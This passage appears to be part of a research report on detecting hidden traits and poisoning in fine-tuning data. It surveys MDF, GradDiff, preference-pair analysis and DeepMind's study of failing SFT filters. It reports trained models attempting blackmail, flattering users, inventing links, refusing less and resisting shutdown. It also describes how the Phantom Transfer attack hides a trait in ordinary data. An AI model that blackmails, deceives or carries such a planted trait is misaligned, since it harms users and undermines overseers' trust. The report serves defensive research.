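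Wang and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a separate vector for each trait, called Manipulating Data Features (MDF):

1. Run the untrained model on the training examples, record its activations at the last token of each example, and average them.
2. Ask the untrained model test questions while adding α times this average to its activations, where α sets the strength.
3. Count how often the answers show the behaviour of concern, and use that rate as the prediction for the trained model.

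The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on four datasets, each designed to create one preference without mentioning it.

| Preference | Untrained model | Prediction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

MDF predicted the right direction for three of the four. Its predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. For New York City, it predicted a small rise, but the preference almost disappeared.

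General drift may explain the New York result, because fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the preference for New York, to 0.8%. The biased data left the preference slightly higher than that, so MDF may have detected the bias but missed the drift. A company with a trusted reference dataset could allow for drift by running MDF on both datasets and comparing the predictions.

The predictions also look better than they would in practice because Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A team that has not yet trained the model cannot know which strength is best. With 32 of the Reagan examples, the prediction was a rise from 9.4% to 18.8% at a strength of 1, a rise to 21.4% at 2 and a fall to 3.2% at 3. The researchers also counted changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied by model and task, so the results don't give a clear false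 alarm rate.

MDF did no better at distinguishing secure from insecure code. The untrained model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of test prompts, and MDF predicted that this would rise to about 45% after training on either kind of code. The actual rates were 47.85% for secure code and 45.40% for insecure code, so the apparently safer data led to slightly more unsafe answers in this test. MDF's main advantage is speed, as the panda prediction took 449 seconds of computation, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

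All the examples in each preference dataset came from a biased source. Four such examples were enough to predict a rise in the preference for Reagan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and leave it for future work. In the company's candidate dataset, 250 altered pairs would move the average activation only 1/400 of the way from ordinary to altered examples.

The company could subtract the reference's average from the candidate's and multiply the difference by 400 to restore the signal, but this would also multiply the noise. With 100,000 examples in each dataset, the noise along any one direction would be about 1.8 times the standard deviation of ordinary examples. The prediction would be informative only if the altered pairs differed from ordinary ones by several standard deviations along the direction that controls the behaviour.

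### GradDiff and matched clean data

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda address traits that are subtle and spread across a dataset. They note that asking a language model to judge each document can work well when a behaviour is obvious in individual documents. Their method for harder cases, GradDiff, aims to identify the hidden trait without a description of it. Gradients show how training on an example would change a model, so they are more directly related to the example's effect than activations are.

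Rosser and colleagues tested GradDiff on data from Phantom Transfer, an attack that hides a trait in ordinary instruction data. A teacher model with the trait answers general prompts, and then a keyword filter and a language model remove every answer that mentions or hints at the trait. The test data included both poisoned and clean datasets from the teacher, and the researchers report that they could identify the poisoned trait.

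Few teams have a clean version of a suspicious dataset. The company could create one by having a trusted model answer the candidate dataset's prompts, but the two sets of answers would also differ because the models ordinarily write in different styles. Clarke and colleagues note that the main Phantom Transfer results used training sets in which all the data was poisoned. Those results are therefore weak evidence about a dataset with 250 altered pairs among 100,000.

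### Preferred and rejected answers

Preference data makes it easier to find a reference, because each prompt has a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, so the differences between them are a guide to what the model will learn. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. The work comes from Goodfire, which also released the sparse autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used.

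Their main method also uses sparse autoencoder latents:

1. Group latents that tend to be active together, so that each group represents a broader concept.
2. Group the preference pairs by the concepts in their answers, ignoring which answer was chosen.
3. For each group of pairs, measure how much more often a concept appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for all other pairs.
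4. Keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

Ignoring the choice in step 2 prevents the grouping from creating the difference that step 3 measures. Subtracting in step 3 removes effects found throughout the dataset, such as chosen answers being longer.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed. A second version, which starts from groups of similar prompts, explained 58%. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this version did worse because its groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. In Dolci, 0.1% is about 260 pairs, close to the company's 250.

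The method found side effects that a general evaluation could easily miss. Training on Dolci made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In some pairs, a harmful request was framed as fiction, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the model's overall tendency to flatter users hardly changed, but that it flattered them more in response to nonsensical ideas about physics. The model also gave more links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented. One group of pairs taught it to write enthusiastically about people passing gas in a pond and killing the fish.

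The 90% figure measures agreement between predicted and actual changes in the same set of latents. A behaviour without a latent would be missing from both the predicted and the actual changes, so it would not lower the score. The figure also describes the overall pattern across concepts. It doesn't measure the probability of detecting a particular alteration or of flagging harmless data.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the data. In one trial they rewrote or replaced the answers to 5% of the prompts, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a standard set of tasks. Several changes to the training process greatly reduced this, but the researchers had given these methods a direction for the trait, derived from separate examples. The trial therefore tested how well the methods could suppress a known trait, and the altered fraction was 20 times the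 company's. Some of the problems that the method discovered in the original data, including the invented links and the flattery about physics, were only partly fixed.

This method needs two answers per prompt, and the company's fine-tuning data has only one. The company's current assistant could generate the second answer for every prompt. The comparison would then pick up differences in wording between the assistant and the supplier as well as any alteration, but measuring each group against the rest of the data would remove the differences that occur everywhere.

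### Reading a dataset for side effects

A person or a language model can also read a dataset and guess what a model would learn from it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a large collection of datasets for testing such guesses. Researchers previously knew of only dozens of datasets with unexpected side effects, and had built most of them by hand. In one accidental case, a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

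The collection, from the research organisation Transluce, contains 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Each dataset has about 150 prompts and answers. Ye and colleagues looked for three properties:

- Training on the dataset makes a model show the behaviour more often.
- The dataset reads like ordinary fine-tuning data.
- Language models that read the dataset have trouble predicting the behaviour.

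They used several search methods to find candidates. One repeatedly edited short descriptions of datasets, generated data from them, trained a small model on that data and kept the most successful descriptions. Another trained a language model to rewrite real answers so that they had the desired effect. Separate, stronger models then rescored the candidates, because a long search can find data that exploits its judge's weaknesses.

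In a test with 64 datasets that varied in how surprising their effects were, machine-learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

An accuracy of 86% is useful for deciding what to investigate but too low for a routine alarm. Suppose one candidate dataset in 100 has a particular side effect, and a model classifies both affected and unaffected datasets correctly 86% of the time. About 6% of its alarms would be correct. The actual share of correct alarms could be higher or lower, because random guessing would score 50% on the test, and the test did not measure false alarms on harmless data.

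The company's 250 altered pairs would outnumber the pairs in a typical dataset from the collection. But Ye and colleagues trained models on each small dataset alone, and the company would mix its altered pairs with 99,750 others. The experiments with German lists and bird names suggest that mixing could strengthen or weaken an effect. A language model that reads only a sample of the company's candidate could miss every altered pair.

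The search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the side effects also appeared in larger models and other model families. The company could therefore learn from an inexpensive trial before the main training run, in which it fine-tunes one small model on the whole candidate and another on the reference, then compares their answers to the same questions. The model trained on the reference controls for general drift. Repeating both runs with different random seeds would show how much the answers vary by chance. The trial could still miss a side effect that only a larger model would learn, or a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the questions.

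### Replacing suspects instead of deleting them

Filtering out training examples that seem to cause a harmful trait may not remove the trait from the model. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal analysis from June 2026, considers seven possible reasons for this in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on examples of good answers. For example, the filter might miss mild versions of the trait, or the model might infer from the remaining data what kind of assistant it should be and adopt the trait as part of that character.

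They started with a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet had this training. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo, an open model, using answers from different teacher models. They then tested for three traits:

- doubting that the year is really 2026 when summarising recent documents
- attempting blackmail in an artificial scenario
- expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism

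The student showed the first two traits when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These traits largely disappeared when the researchers instead used the original Olmo answers, which came from two other models, or new answers from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The prompts were the same each time, so comparing only the prompts would have found no difference. The choice of teacher had little effect on negative emotion. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation because the teacher and student had different initial weights.

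The researchers then changed only some of the answers. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail when the researchers replaced or deleted the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved role-play. In each case, using Gemini's answers for only that small group and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the trait.

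One plausible explanation is that a replacement answer teaches the model a different behaviour, while after a deletion the model still generalises from milder traces in the remaining answers. Google DeepMind has not established which features of those answers are responsible. Deleting examples worked much better against the image backdoors Yang and colleagues studied, where the attack depended on a specific trigger and the detector found nearly every poisoned image.

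The company should therefore consider keeping the prompts of its suspected pairs and getting new answers from a trusted source. This would also preserve topics that deleting the pairs might remove almost entirely. The company could then repeat the small training trial to check whether the trait had gone.

Some traits also come from several parts of a dataset. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, confusion about dates rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while fewer Gemini answers seemed to be enough for blackmail. In another test, they used Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts (under 1%), all from a set of safety-related requests that at least one of the two models had refused. This increased blackmail, even though the set had no obvious connection with it.
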